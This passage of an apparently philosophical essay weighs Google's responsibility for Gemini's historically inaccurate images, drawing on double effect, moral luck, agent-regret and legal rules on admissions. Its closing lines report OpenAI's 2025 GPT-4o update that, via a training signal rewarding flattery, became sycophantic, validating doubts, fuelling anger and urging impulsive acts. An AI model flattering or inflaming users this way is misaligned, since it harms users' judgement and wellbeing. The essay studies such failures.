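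The Bigman experiments include a likely example. In one of them, 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination. Their ratings averaged 49.08 out of 100 when an algorithm had evaluated the applicants and 66.58 when a human had. An algorithm has no dislike of women, so it is reasonable not to consider it prejudiced. But the company may still have intended to discriminate when it chose the algorithm, or failed to check the results carefully. Bigman and colleagues don't claim that the lower outrage is irrational, but they warn that it could make discrimination easier to overlook.

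People may judge differently when asked about the company's conduct. In another of the studies, 458 participants rated their outrage at the company after learning how it screened applicants, and again after learning that the screening discriminated against women. Those who read about an algorithm were angrier at first, at 23.58 against 11.42 for those who read about a human, because many of them disapproved of using an algorithm at all. After they learned of the discrimination, using an algorithm did not make participants any less angry with the company. Outrage averaged 64.50 for the company with the algorithm and 60.15 for the company with the human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

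## Arguments that an admitted error increases responsibility

Raghavan named Google's tuning as the cause of the error, said which cases the tuning had clearly got wrong, and promised to test the feature before bringing it back. Each statement gives critics a reason to hold Google more responsible than if it had only announced the pause.

"More responsible" can mean two things. Suppose a guest knocks over a lamp while alone in a room. If he tells his host, he reveals that he broke it, but he was already responsible when it fell. If he also promises to replace it by Friday, he takes on a new obligation.

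### Google's tuning as the cause

Before Google explained itself, someone could have blamed the training data, which is known to be lopsided, or the users, who might have typed the variety into their requests. Raghavan ruled out both as complete explanations when he wrote that "our tuning" had failed to account for certain cases. Critics can argue from this as follows:

1. Anyone whose own choices cause a bad result has to answer for it.
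2. Google admits that its own tuning caused the pictures.
3. So Google has to answer for the pictures and can't blame the training data or the users alone.

If Google's tuning caused the pictures, Google was already responsible for them on 20 February, and its later admission added no new responsibility. Denying the cause would have left it just as responsible, and would also have been dishonest. The admission still matters in practice, because outsiders couldn't inspect the system, and a company can easily ignore a responsibility that nobody can establish.

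### The standard Google accepted

Raghavan accepted a standard for judging Gemini's later pictures when he wrote that some cases "should clearly not show a range". Adobe accepted no such standard when its image generator, Firefly, drew Black soldiers in Nazi Germany and Black Founding Fathers. According to The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality*, Adobe replied that Firefly isn't "meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". If Gemini draws a Black soldier in Nazi Germany again, Google will have failed by its own standard, whereas Adobe can say that it never offered accurate history if Firefly does the same.

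But if companies are accountable only to standards they accept, they are better off accepting none. An image of a Black soldier in the German army of 1945 misleads a user of Adobe's Firefly as much as a Gemini user, and Adobe's disclaimer does little for someone who hasn't read it. So some standard of accuracy probably applied to both companies, whether or not they accepted it. By accepting one, Google mainly made its standard specific enough to check.

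The standard is also narrower than some critics wanted. In a letter to Pichai on 3 June, the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J. D. Vance wrote that they expected Google's systems, at a minimum, to represent "observable, irrefutable and objective facts" (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). Raghavan promised only that pictures should match what users ask for, and he warned in the same post that Gemini might be unreliable on "hot-button topics", which could easily include pictures of race and history.

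### Notice of the fault

Once a developer knows of a fault, it has notice and can no longer call the fault's continuation unforeseen. Google had notice by 21 February, the day before the pause, when it posted on X that Gemini was "missing the mark here", according to AllSides' *Google pauses Gemini AI image generator after it created inaccurate historical pictures* (2024).

The pause mattered because Google knew about the error by then. At the hypothetical rate of 100 faulty pictures a day, Gemini would have produced about 18,000 more if Google had left the feature on for six months while it worked on the tuning. Google could not have called those pictures unforeseen, whatever its state of mind at the launch.

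However, Google was on notice once it learned of the fault, and would have been even if it had read the posts on X and said nothing. Its admission only proves that it knew by a certain date.

Other companies are a partial exception, because Google's admission gave them notice too. After Raghavan's explanation on 23 February, they could have tested their own image generators with a few historical requests. A week later, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported the same kind of mistakes in Meta's generator, Imagine. Albergotti's *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (2024), which carries an update dated 13 March, showed German soldiers that Firefly had drawn. By then neither Meta nor Adobe could plausibly call the risk unknown, although each would have needed some time to find and fix the fault.

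Raghavan's wording also put Google on notice of a general fault. He said that Gemini showed a range of people in cases that clearly shouldn't have one, so Google couldn't later say that it had known only about soldiers, popes and founders. But his wording didn't cover every way that tuning can go wrong. If Gemini had started misquoting historical speeches, for example, that would have been a new problem.

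### Duties to repair, test and explain

Raghavan also promised in his post "extensive testing" before the feature came back and continued action on any issues afterwards. Because promises create obligations, this is the clearest way the admission added to Google's responsibility.

A company that knows its product is faulty should fix or withdraw it, even if it has promised nothing. Google also owed extensive testing because it had promised it. Without that promise, Google could have restored the feature after changing one line of an instruction and claimed to have done its duty.

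It is harder to say whether the admission created a duty to explain the error. Google owed an explanation because it had built the system, and even withdrawing the feature for good wouldn't have provided one. Raghavan didn't promise a fuller account, but when he wrote that the tuning "failed to account for" certain cases, he showed people what to ask about, and only Google could answer. In their letter, the senators asked whether Google had known about the problems before the release and which decisions had led to the images of "diverse" founding fathers.

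### Agent-regret and harm without fault

Google was probably careless, but it might owe a response even if it hadn't been. In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) adds that the driver was sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darted out. Anyone who hears about this regrets that the child died. The driver also regrets that he killed the child, a feeling Williams called agent-regret. Williams thought the driver might want to make amends, and that we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily.

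In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz discusses a real driver under the name Patricia. The sun blinded her, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. She couldn't stand her friends telling her repeatedly that it was "just an accident". Wojtowicz suggests that they made the death sound like something that had merely happened to her, when she knew she had done it. People could make a similar complaint about Raghavan's remark that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong", because it makes the pictures sound like something that happened to Google.

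Agent-regret also has everyday forms, which are closer to the Gemini case. If you spill a stranger's pint in a pub, you apologise and offer to buy another, even if you were being careful. Similarly, Google would have owed its users an acknowledgement and a repair even if it had tested Gemini thoroughly.

Philosophers disagree about how much more a faultless person owes. According to Wojtowicz, Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie think the driver should put up with the family's resentment for their sake, much as if he had been at fault. Wojtowicz objects that this understates the difference between a faultless driver and one who was slightly drunk and not wearing his glasses. The same concern applies to software, because developers have less reason to be careful if the public treats a careful developer like a careless one.

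*Reasons for Regret*, another paper on Williams, supports the idea that an admission can create responsibility. It argues that a person who feels agent-regret accepts the action as his own and so takes a kind of responsibility for it, even if it was accidental. A company presumably feels nothing, but it can do something similar by publicly treating a result as its own doing. This kind of responsibility is different from blame. Patricia didn't become guilty of anything by writing to the state's attorney to ask to go to prison.

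Wojtowicz notes that a negligent person might feel guilt about the negligence and agent-regret about a result he didn't expect. This combination fits Google best, because the company was to blame for testing too little and owed people a response to the pictures whether or not it could have predicted how far they would spread.

### Other developers and moral luck

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagines a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop before hitting and killing the child, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has little to blame himself for, although he was equally negligent and had no control over whether a child ran into the road. Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge people for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control.

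Google's competitors may have had this kind of luck. OpenAI's leaked instruction for DALL-E 3 also had no explicit exception for history, but it caused no comparable scandal. Meta's Imagine drew a group of Asian women for "a group of people in American colonial times", according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024), but it never became as notorious as Gemini.

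One answer is to judge the decision only by the risks at the time. Two developers who launched with the same instruction and the same tests would then be equally to blame, even if only one of them ended up in the news. Nagel quotes Adam Smith, who thought this rule was fair but that hardly anyone follows it in particular cases. In cases of negligence, Nagel suggests, people seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. If two developers each score 2 for carelessness, and the harm scores 10 for one and 1 for the other, people will judge them at 20 and 2. The formula describes a familiar habit, but it can't be quite right, because a negligent driver who hits nobody would score zero, and Nagel agrees that he is slightly to blame.

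Nagel doesn't claim to solve the problem, but developers are easier to compare than drivers because much of the difference between Gemini and its competitors was publicity. A child's death is a further harm, whereas posting a faulty picture on X doesn't make it any more inaccurate, though it can offend more people. So a developer with a similar instruction, similar testing and no scandal deserves about as much blame as Google, although fewer people will demand an explanation from it.

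Adobe may deserve more blame for the pictures Firefly produced in March than Google does for Gemini's, because Google had publicly described the fault by then. This assumes that a similar adjustment caused Firefly's pictures, which The Decoder suspected but couldn't confirm.

### Protection for people who report mistakes

If admissions increase responsibility, companies have a reason to avoid them. Defenders of leniency can argue:

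1. If admitting an error costs a company more than hiding it, companies will tend to hide their errors.
2. Hidden errors take longer to fix, and other developers can't learn from them.
3. So the public shouldn't hold a company more responsible because it admitted an error.

The first two steps are plausible, but the third doesn't follow. At most, the first two show that the public should be careful about penalising a company for its admission. A parent may decide not to punish a child who owns up to breaking a window, without thinking the child any less responsible. Two American rules make similar compromises.

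*Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. The drafting committee's first reason was that people also take precautions after pure accidents. An English judge, Baron Bramwell, had mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The committee's second reason, which it found stronger, was that courts shouldn't discourage people from improving safety.

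By the same reasoning, Google's better testing in August doesn't prove that it was careless in February, but it may help show that better testing had been possible. Rule 407 allows evidence of later improvements for that purpose if the defendant disputes the point. For example, in *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), Boeing was sued for using a part whose allegedly defective design had caused a plane crash. An appeals court allowed evidence of a later design change to show that design changes and safeguards were feasible.

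*Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence also shields repairs, but it lets plaintiffs use a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect as proof of the defect. A company that fears lawsuits might therefore prefer to fix a fault quietly. Repairs may not need much protection anyway. A legal commentary on vLex points out that an earlier accident can already prove that an owner had notice of a danger, so any lawyer would tell the owner to make the repair.

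The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects the report itself. Pilots, mechanics and others report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, doesn't use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can then find that the person broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

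- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

Google would have a mixed record under similar conditions. It says the fault was inadvertent, and Raghavan explained it three days after complaints began to spread. But if a reasonable team should have noticed the fault at the launch on 1 February, his explanation 22 days later came too late. The first condition, inadvertence, is also harder to apply to a company whose records outsiders can't see.

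The FAA's reporting scheme is a good model in one respect, since it lets the agency record that a pilot broke a rule and still waive the penalty because he reported it. Its confidentiality would not suit every purpose, however. Developers could learn from each other's mistakes through anonymous reports, but users need to know which product contains a hidden diversity instruction.

### Admitting a fault after exposure

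Google deserves little credit for admitting that the pictures were inaccurate, because it did so only after users had published them and anyone could see the inaccuracy. Someone who admits an error before anyone suspects him takes a greater risk and tells people something they might never have found out.

Google's explanation deserves more credit for the information it added. Raghavan confirmed the tuning, which outsiders had suspected but couldn't verify. He also said that the refusals were a separate failure, which few would have guessed from the screenshots.

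The FAA's conditions suggest that an admission can still earn some leniency after someone else has noticed the mistake, since they don't exclude a pilot who then reports it in time. Google's quick admission therefore counts in its favour. But if Solana's sources are right that someone had warned the team before the launch, Google had already passed up the chance to speak up when it would have helped users most.

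### What Google promised and what it did

Pichai told staff in late February that Google was already making progress on some prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*. The table compares what Raghavan and Pichai promised with what Google announced when it brought the feature back.

| Promise in February | Announcement in August |
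|---|---|
| Improve the feature significantly before restoring it | A new model, Imagen 3, and unspecified technical improvements |
| Test extensively | Improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, without results |
| Act on any issues Google identifies | Listen to feedback from early users |
| Change structures, product guidelines and launch processes | "Clear product principles", but nothing about structures or launches |

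Once Google had notice, it took the most important step and stopped producing the pictures until it had worked on the problem. It also restored the feature cautiously. In October, PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that only subscribers with early access, who paid $19.99 a month after a free trial, could generate images of people. A small release limits the damage from any remaining fault, but it also means that paying customers help to find it.

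In its August announcement, Google didn't mention the February pictures, explain how the old tuning had worked, or say whether Gemini still varied the people in its images without telling the user. It wrote that users "remain in control of the creative process", which would be hard to reconcile with hidden changes to their requests. Because Google replaced the model at the same time, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had corrected the tuning or whether the new model behaved differently for other reasons.

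The senators' letter shows that Google hadn't satisfied them by June. They thanked it for responding quickly to the faulty images, but complained that it had made no public statement about Gemini's text answers and had given no concrete steps to fix them. Google may have replied privately or published more elsewhere, but the August announcement supplied none of the details that Raghavan had left out of his post.

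### Lower blame for the past and more duties for the future

If Google's account is true, people have reason to blame it less for the pictures than they would blame a company that wanted them. But because Google admitted the error, they can also demand more from it, such as the testing it promised and an explanation of why the tuning failed. The two claims are consistent because the blame Google deserves depends on its attitude before the launch, while its new duties concern what it does next.

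Sometimes an admission increases blame for past conduct. If Google had admitted that its managers understood a warning about historical pictures and launched the feature anyway, it would have been more candid, and people would rightly have blamed it more. A partial admission that left out such a warning might reduce public blame, but Google wouldn't deserve the reduction.

If Gemini had returned in August with the same fault, a lack of intent would have excused very little, even if Google was again telling the truth about it, because the company had known for six months what to test for. The new duties that come with admitting an error also do little good if nobody can check whether the company has met them, and users had to take Google's word that it had tested as promised.

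## Whether unintended slant differs morally from deliberate slant

Suppose two companies' image generators produce the same picture of a Black soldier in the German army of 1943. One company wanted to give users a false picture of history, while the other wanted variety in pictures of people such as dog walkers and forgot to make an exception for historical scenes. Many people would think worse of the first company. Others would say that both companies chose their tuning and gave users the same falsehood, so their intentions don't matter.

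### The argument for equivalence

Someone who sees no moral difference can argue:

1. The developer knowingly chose the tuning.
2. The tuning produced the slant.
3. Users received the same false pictures as they would have under a deliberate plan.
4. Only a developer's knowing choices and their effects matter when we judge what it did.
5. So unintended slant is as wrong as deliberate slant.

The fourth premise is attractive because outsiders can rarely verify what a developer intended, and a user who gets a false idea of 1943 is just as misinformed even if the developer meant well.

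The weak point is the word "knowingly", which can mean knowing that one made a choice or knowing what the choice would do. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) mentions a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, killing a number of people. A merchant who sold the same oil believing it was safe would also knowingly sell oil, but he wouldn't knowingly poison anyone.

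The argument is persuasive only if "knowingly" means one thing in the first premise and another in the fourth. If the word means only that the developer knew it was choosing a tuning, the first premise is true of Google, but the fourth is implausible because it makes the ignorant merchant as bad as the poisoners. If the word means that the developer knew the tuning would falsify history, the fourth premise is much more plausible, but nobody has shown that the first is true of Google.

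A critic can repair the argument by limiting it to developers who knew what their tuning would do. Foot's example of merchants who knowingly sell poisonous oil supports this narrower argument. She compares them with gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, but Foot thinks that both law and morality would treat them as murderers, like the gravediggers.

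### Six developers with the same pictures

Six hypothetical developers have image generators that produce exactly the same pictures, including the soldier. The developers differ only in what they wanted and what they knew.

| Developer | Blame | Deception | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the slant secretly | Heaviest | Misleads users about history and about its aims | Fix the pictures and admit the plan |
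| Seeks the slant openly | Depends on its reasons and on whom the pictures hurt | None towards users who know the policy | Keep the policy where users will see it |
| Foresees the slant and accepts it | Heavy if a simple exception would have prevented it | Misleads users if it promises accuracy | Fix it before launch, or at least warn users |
| Ignores a warning | Nearly as heavy, if it understood the warning | Misleads users if it later calls the fault unforeseeable | Investigate before launch |
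| Never asks | Lighter, for carelessness | None, unless it claims to have checked | Fix it on learning of it |
| Discovers the slant and leaves it | Light for the early pictures, heavy for the later ones | Misleads users if it keeps promising accuracy | Fix it at once |

The developer who seeks the slant openly shows that intending inaccurate pictures isn't always wrong. Theatre companies cast historical roles without regard to race, and an image generator could do the same if its users knew. Its developer would intend every inaccurate picture and might wrong nobody, whereas the developer who never asks misleads people by accident. But openness prevents only deception, and not all of it, because users share pictures with people who have never read the policy. If a developer announced that it would always draw criminals as members of one ethnic group, the pictures would still insult that group.

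A developer that ignores a warning is harder to judge, because it may have been reckless or may have honestly concluded that the warning was mistaken.

The developer who discovers the slant may not have changed any code since the launch, and might say that it is merely letting something happen. Foot compares this kind of allowing to leaving a leaking tap running. She also notes that a person can deliberately allow something because he wants it. So if the developer leaves the slant in place because it likes the results, the slant is deliberate from then on. If it leaves the slant because repairs are expensive, it is in the same position as the developer who foresaw the slant and accepted it.

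Motive matters less to the duty to correct a slant. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, imagines a choice between saving 100 people from being pushed off a cliff by a murderer and 101 others from stumbling off one. He would save the 101, provided that the murderer couldn't strike again. By the same reasoning, a company that has time to repair only one of two slants should repair the one that misleads more people, even if the other was deliberate.

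### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to show that aiming at harm is worse than foreseeing it. As Foot defines it, a person may sometimes knowingly cause a result that he may not aim at, either as a goal or as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians. Supporters think that only the tactical bomber's raid can be permissible.

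The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse every foreseen harm. In one Catholic formulation, the act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must not want the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the bad. The agent must also avoid the bad effect if he could get the good one without it. Suppose a developer foresees that a model trained to vary the people in images of dog walkers will also produce inaccurate images of historical soldiers. The developer fails that last requirement if an exception for historical prompts would have solved the problem. If no exception worked reliably, the developer would have a better case, but it might still have to delay the launch. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

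Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, tries to say exactly how the two bombers differ. He asks each of them whether he would have been less likely to bomb if he had believed that no civilians would die. Their answers depend on which of their other beliefs change too:

- If no other belief changes, both say no. The terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale.
- If every causally connected belief changes, both say yes. The tactical bomber thinks he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so he takes their survival to mean that the factory is still standing.
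- If only beliefs about the consequences of the deaths change, the terror bomber says yes, because morale would hold, and the tactical bomber says no.

The third version also distinguishes developers who wanted false history from those who merely foresaw it. Suppose we ask whether they would have been less likely to use the tuning if they had believed that it would not affect historical images. The first group would say yes, while the second would say no and would probably have been relieved.

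Bennett accepts that the bombers' intentions differ but can't see why the difference matters morally. Both would rather have the civilians die than call off the raid. Both would even be glad to hear that many had died, since the tactical bomber would take this as evidence that he hit the factory. Bennett's argument is hard to answer if the two raids are equally certain to kill the same number of people. It also counts against a developer who accepts false history to avoid delaying a launch, because that developer is willing to mislead users for its own convenience.

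### A side effect, or the instruction carried out?

Nate Silver wrote in a post quoted by Stratechery that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". If the instruction was to diversify all the people it drew, then drawing a soldier as Black appears to follow that instruction, and it seems odd to call the result a side effect.

Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of closeness. Foot imagines explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in the entrance. They blow him up with dynamite and say they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot finds this ridiculous because his death is too close to what they were aiming at, but admits it is hard to say what counts as too close.

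Bennett argues that a terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only until the enemy believes they are dead and gives up. If they could come back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. So by a strict use of Bennett's test, the bomber doesn't intend their deaths. Bennett finds this absurd and takes it as a reason not to build a moral theory on the distinction between intended and foreseen harm.

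In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Alexander Pruss argues that the bomber does intend the civilians' deaths, because his chosen way of making them seem dead is to make them dead. But *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out a problem with this kind of answer. Suppose your only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Thomas Aquinas, to whom philosophers usually trace the doctrine, want to say that you can intend only to stop him. By the same reasoning as in the bomber's case, though, you may also intend to kill him, since killing him is your way of stopping him.

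Pruss's answer does hold for a developer that had historical requests in mind. If the developer decided that pictures of the German army in 1943 should include Black soldiers, it couldn't call the false history a by-product, because misrepresenting the army was how it added variety.

A developer who was thinking only about dog walkers is in a different position. Bennett argues that people intend kinds of events and can't intend a particular event that hasn't happened yet, so the question is what kind of picture the developer had in mind. Raghavan described Google's aim as giving users a range of people when they may want one, which is narrower than "diversify every person". An instruction can work exactly as written and still have a result its author never wanted, as when an alarm wakes the household on a Sunday. Silver's account of Gemini's instruction and Google's account of its aim can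 therefore both be true.

Bennett discusses a suggestion by Gilbert Harman that is less helpful to Google. Harman says that if someone thinks of two results only together, without distinguishing them, we shouldn't claim that they intend one and not the other. So if Google's engineers thought only "vary everyone", the company can't say afterwards that it intended to vary everyone except historical figures. But if nobody noticed that "everyone" included people whose appearance is documented, intending to vary everyone isn't the same as intending to falsify history.

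The problem is sharper for ordinary pictures, because adding variety to mostly white pictures means showing a smaller share of white people. Foot says we can't treat two descriptions of one event as two events, one aimed at and the other not. So Google can't call the smaller share of white people a side effect of the variety it wanted. But this doesn't make the tuning wrong, since reducing the white share of dog walkers from 95 to 70 percent might make the pictures more realistic.

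### Thomson and Scanlon on intention and permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that a person's intentions don't normally determine whether an action is permissible. In one of Thomson's examples, quoted by McMahan, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. It would be strange to tell him that he may if he intends to destroy the site but not if he intends to kill the children, because he would have to decide by "looking inward". Thomson thinks the answer depends on facts about the world, such as what the bombs will destroy and what that will achieve.

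An engineer who asks whether she may add a diversity instruction should likewise get an answer about the pictures, including how many will be false, whether users will know about the instruction, and whether an exception for history would help. If those facts make the launch wrong, it is wrong for a well-meaning company too. This is the best support for the equivalence argument, but it supports only the claim that both launches are wrong. It leaves open whether both companies are equally to blame. McMahan adds that an act can be permissible given what the person believes, the available evidence, or the facts. So a careful launch with a hidden fault might be permissible given the evidence but wrong given the facts.

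Thomson also describes Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may obviously give her the medicine. By the same reasoning, if a developer tried to falsify history but accidentally made Gemini more accurate, it would be perverse to object to the change. McMahan replies that Alfred may give his wife the medicine with an acceptable intention, but not in order to kill her. Even so, he thinks that in some circumstances other people should encourage Alfred to give it to her anyway.

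A third argument uses a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may divert it. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. The bystander now needs the trolley to hit him, but Thomson still thinks he may divert it. Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, agrees, and adds that nobody he knows of has satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter. McMahan doesn't share their intuition. He asks what the bystander should do if, after diverting the trolley, he finds he can free the person on the side track. McMahan thinks the bystander must free him even though the five will then die, which suggests that he shouldn't have diverted the trolley.

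*Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) describes Scanlon's view that people are drawn to the doctrine of double effect because they confuse the question of whether a person may do something with the question of whether he took the right considerations into account when he decided to do it. A person's reasons usually bear only on the second question, but they affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, which is its significance for the people involved, given why he was willing to do it. On this view, a gangster who pays for a meal only to show off has acted permissibly but has shown his host no respect.

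Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to judge that his reasons reveal attitudes that damage his relations with others, and to change one's own attitude towards him accordingly. So if two developers launch the same faulty tuning, one to mislead users and the other through carelessness, both launches may be equally wrong, but users who learn why have reason to respond differently. They have reason to stop trusting anything the first developer says about its product, and to demand better testing from the second. Bennett similarly thinks that intentions matter for judging people's past conduct but not for deciding what to do.

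Lillehammer doubts that Scanlon can always separate the two questions. Suppose that, just to humiliate you, I tell your friends in front of you that judges threw you out of a talent competition. It's true, and they would have found out anyway. The humiliation seems wrong because of my reason for doing it. Similarly, if a developer left white people out of pictures to insult them, that would be a separate wrong, even if another developer produced identical pictures by accident. Scanlon's view is more convincing for pictures that merely get history wrong, because the main complaint about them is that users may believe something false.

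Scanlon's arguments also damage some versions of double effect more than others. The philosopher Karol Wołk notes that Scanlon presents his target as an absolutist version. Warren Quinn's version permits harm as a means if the benefit is large enough, but it requires a larger benefit than it would for harm as a side effect. On this milder view, a developer would need a better reason to mislead users deliberately than to accept a risk of misleading them.

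### Manipulation, concealment and future conduct

One reason deliberate slant seems worse is that it is often manipulative. Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that some harmful choices are harder to justify because the person choosing presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. A developer that slants images to change what people believe about history treats its users this way. Their false beliefs serve its purpose, whereas a careless developer gains nothing from them.

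Quinn's rule doesn't require the developer to want the harm. A company might secretly vary pictures of doctors to reduce its users' prejudices, and accidentally misinform some of them about history. It didn't want anyone to believe anything false, but it did intend to change users' attitudes without telling them, and that caused the harm. Google's stated reason for its tuning was that users may want a range of people. If that was the whole reason, Google was trying to give users what they wanted, and this complaint doesn't apply.

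Deliberate slant also usually depends on concealment, and in such cases Scanlon agrees that intentions can affect what is permissible. If a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health because he hopes to inherit, he wrongs her by misleading her about his reasons. Raghavan wrote in his post that Gemini "tries to give factual responses to prompts". If a developer published that sentence while secretly tuning its model to give false responses, it would be exploiting its users' trust. Google failed to tell users that it was varying the people in their pictures, but that is less serious than concealing an aim to deceive them.

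The third reason is that a developer who wants a slant has a reason to try something subtler if one instruction doesn't produce it or users expose it. Such a developer is like the judge in Foot's example, who frames an innocent man to calm a mob and has to find another way to kill him if he proves hard to hang. Foot contrasts the judge with the driver of a runaway tram who steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the one man escapes, the driver doesn't then try to kill him.

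Bennett objects that this is only a difference in probability and doesn't show that intention matters in itself. He is right, but users have good reason to care about the probability. Someone deciding whether to keep using a chatbot wants to know whether the developer is likely to mislead them again.

### Carelessness that always errs in one direction

A careless developer can be just as predictable, however. Imagine a company that has never intended a slant but has made ten separate tuning mistakes, all of which favoured the same side. If each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of this would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. The mistakes therefore probably have a common cause. (Ten faulty pictures produced by one instruction would count as one mistake, so Gemini's soldiers, popes and founders don't establish such a pattern.)

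Mistakes can consistently lean one way without anyone intending it. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that the most generous interpretation of Google's tuning was that the company feared criticism, though he thought this was just as bad. A company that expects bad press for too little variety, but not for too much, will check for the first and neglect the second, so its mistakes will lean toward too much.

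For users, a persistent accidental slant can be as misleading as a deliberate one. A company may have an explanation for each failure, as xAI has offered for several by its chatbot Grok, but after enough failures in one direction it can foresee which side the next one will favour, even if it may not know what the mistake will be. If it doesn't then change how it tests, it deserves about as much blame as a developer who foresees a slant and accepts it.

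A company that fails to catch an unintended slant might deserve as much blame as a developer who wants the slant. We could adapt Bennett's test and ask whether the company would have changed its testing sooner if the mistakes had favoured the other side. If it would have, it may have left the fault alone because it liked the results; otherwise, it is probably just bad at testing. Bennett, following Anscombe, thinks that people's intentions depend on which of their beliefs explain what they do. But a timid company might also have acted sooner because mistakes in the other direction would have brought more complaints. To tell these motives apart, investigators could compare how quickly the company fixed mistakes in each direction when they drew similar amounts of criticism.

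### Knobe's chairman

People sometimes use the word "intentionally" for results that nobody wanted. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the harm and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

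Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant sends a squad up a hill without caring that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. Of those who read the first version, 77% said he had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 70% of those who read the second said he had not intentionally taken them out of it.

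Across both experiments, participants rated blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 when the side effect was bad, but praise at only 1.4 when it was good. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why they used "intentionally" differently in the two cases. The philosopher Alfred Mele had held that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, but he retracted this view in response to an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

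In a later paper, Knobe reports that the philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his finding about how people use the word "intentionally" but doubted what it showed. They suggested that people may call the harm intentional to convey that the chairman is to blame, since denying that it was intentional would sound like excusing him. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides explanations of the finding into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't.

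The chairman knew the programme would harm the environment, so he resembles a developer who foresees a slant and accepts it. Knobe's results suggest that many people would say such a developer had falsified history intentionally. They might take "This wasn't what we intended" to mean that Google hadn't foreseen the problem, which is more than Google claimed. The results are less informative about a developer who never thought about history, because the chairman in both stories knew what would happen.

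Knobe's findings also don't show that foreseeing harm is as bad as aiming at it. Knobe himself wrote that ordinary language isn't "a court of final appeal" on whether side effects are intentional. If people call a result intentional because they already blame someone for it, they can't use the word to justify the blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for double effect. Suppose someone diverts a trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower. We may be inclined to say that he intended the worker's death, but not to say so of someone who diverts it to save five people, although the death is a side effect in both cases. Critics and defenders of Google may have made a similar mistake about the ordinary pictures. People would tend to call the change deliberate if they thought it was bad to show fewer white people, and a by-product if they thought it was an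 improvement, even if they agreed about everything Google had known and done.

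## How OpenAI and xAI explained later tuning failures

Google said it had applied a legitimate aim too broadly when Gemini produced the pictures. In 2025, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also denied intending what their chatbots had done, but they gave different reasons. OpenAI blamed a training signal that had rewarded the wrong thing. xAI blamed an unauthorised change in May and old instructions with unexpected effects in July. Each explanation implies something different about who controlled the model and who could have prevented the failure.

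### A training signal that rewarded flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning flattering and too ready to agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

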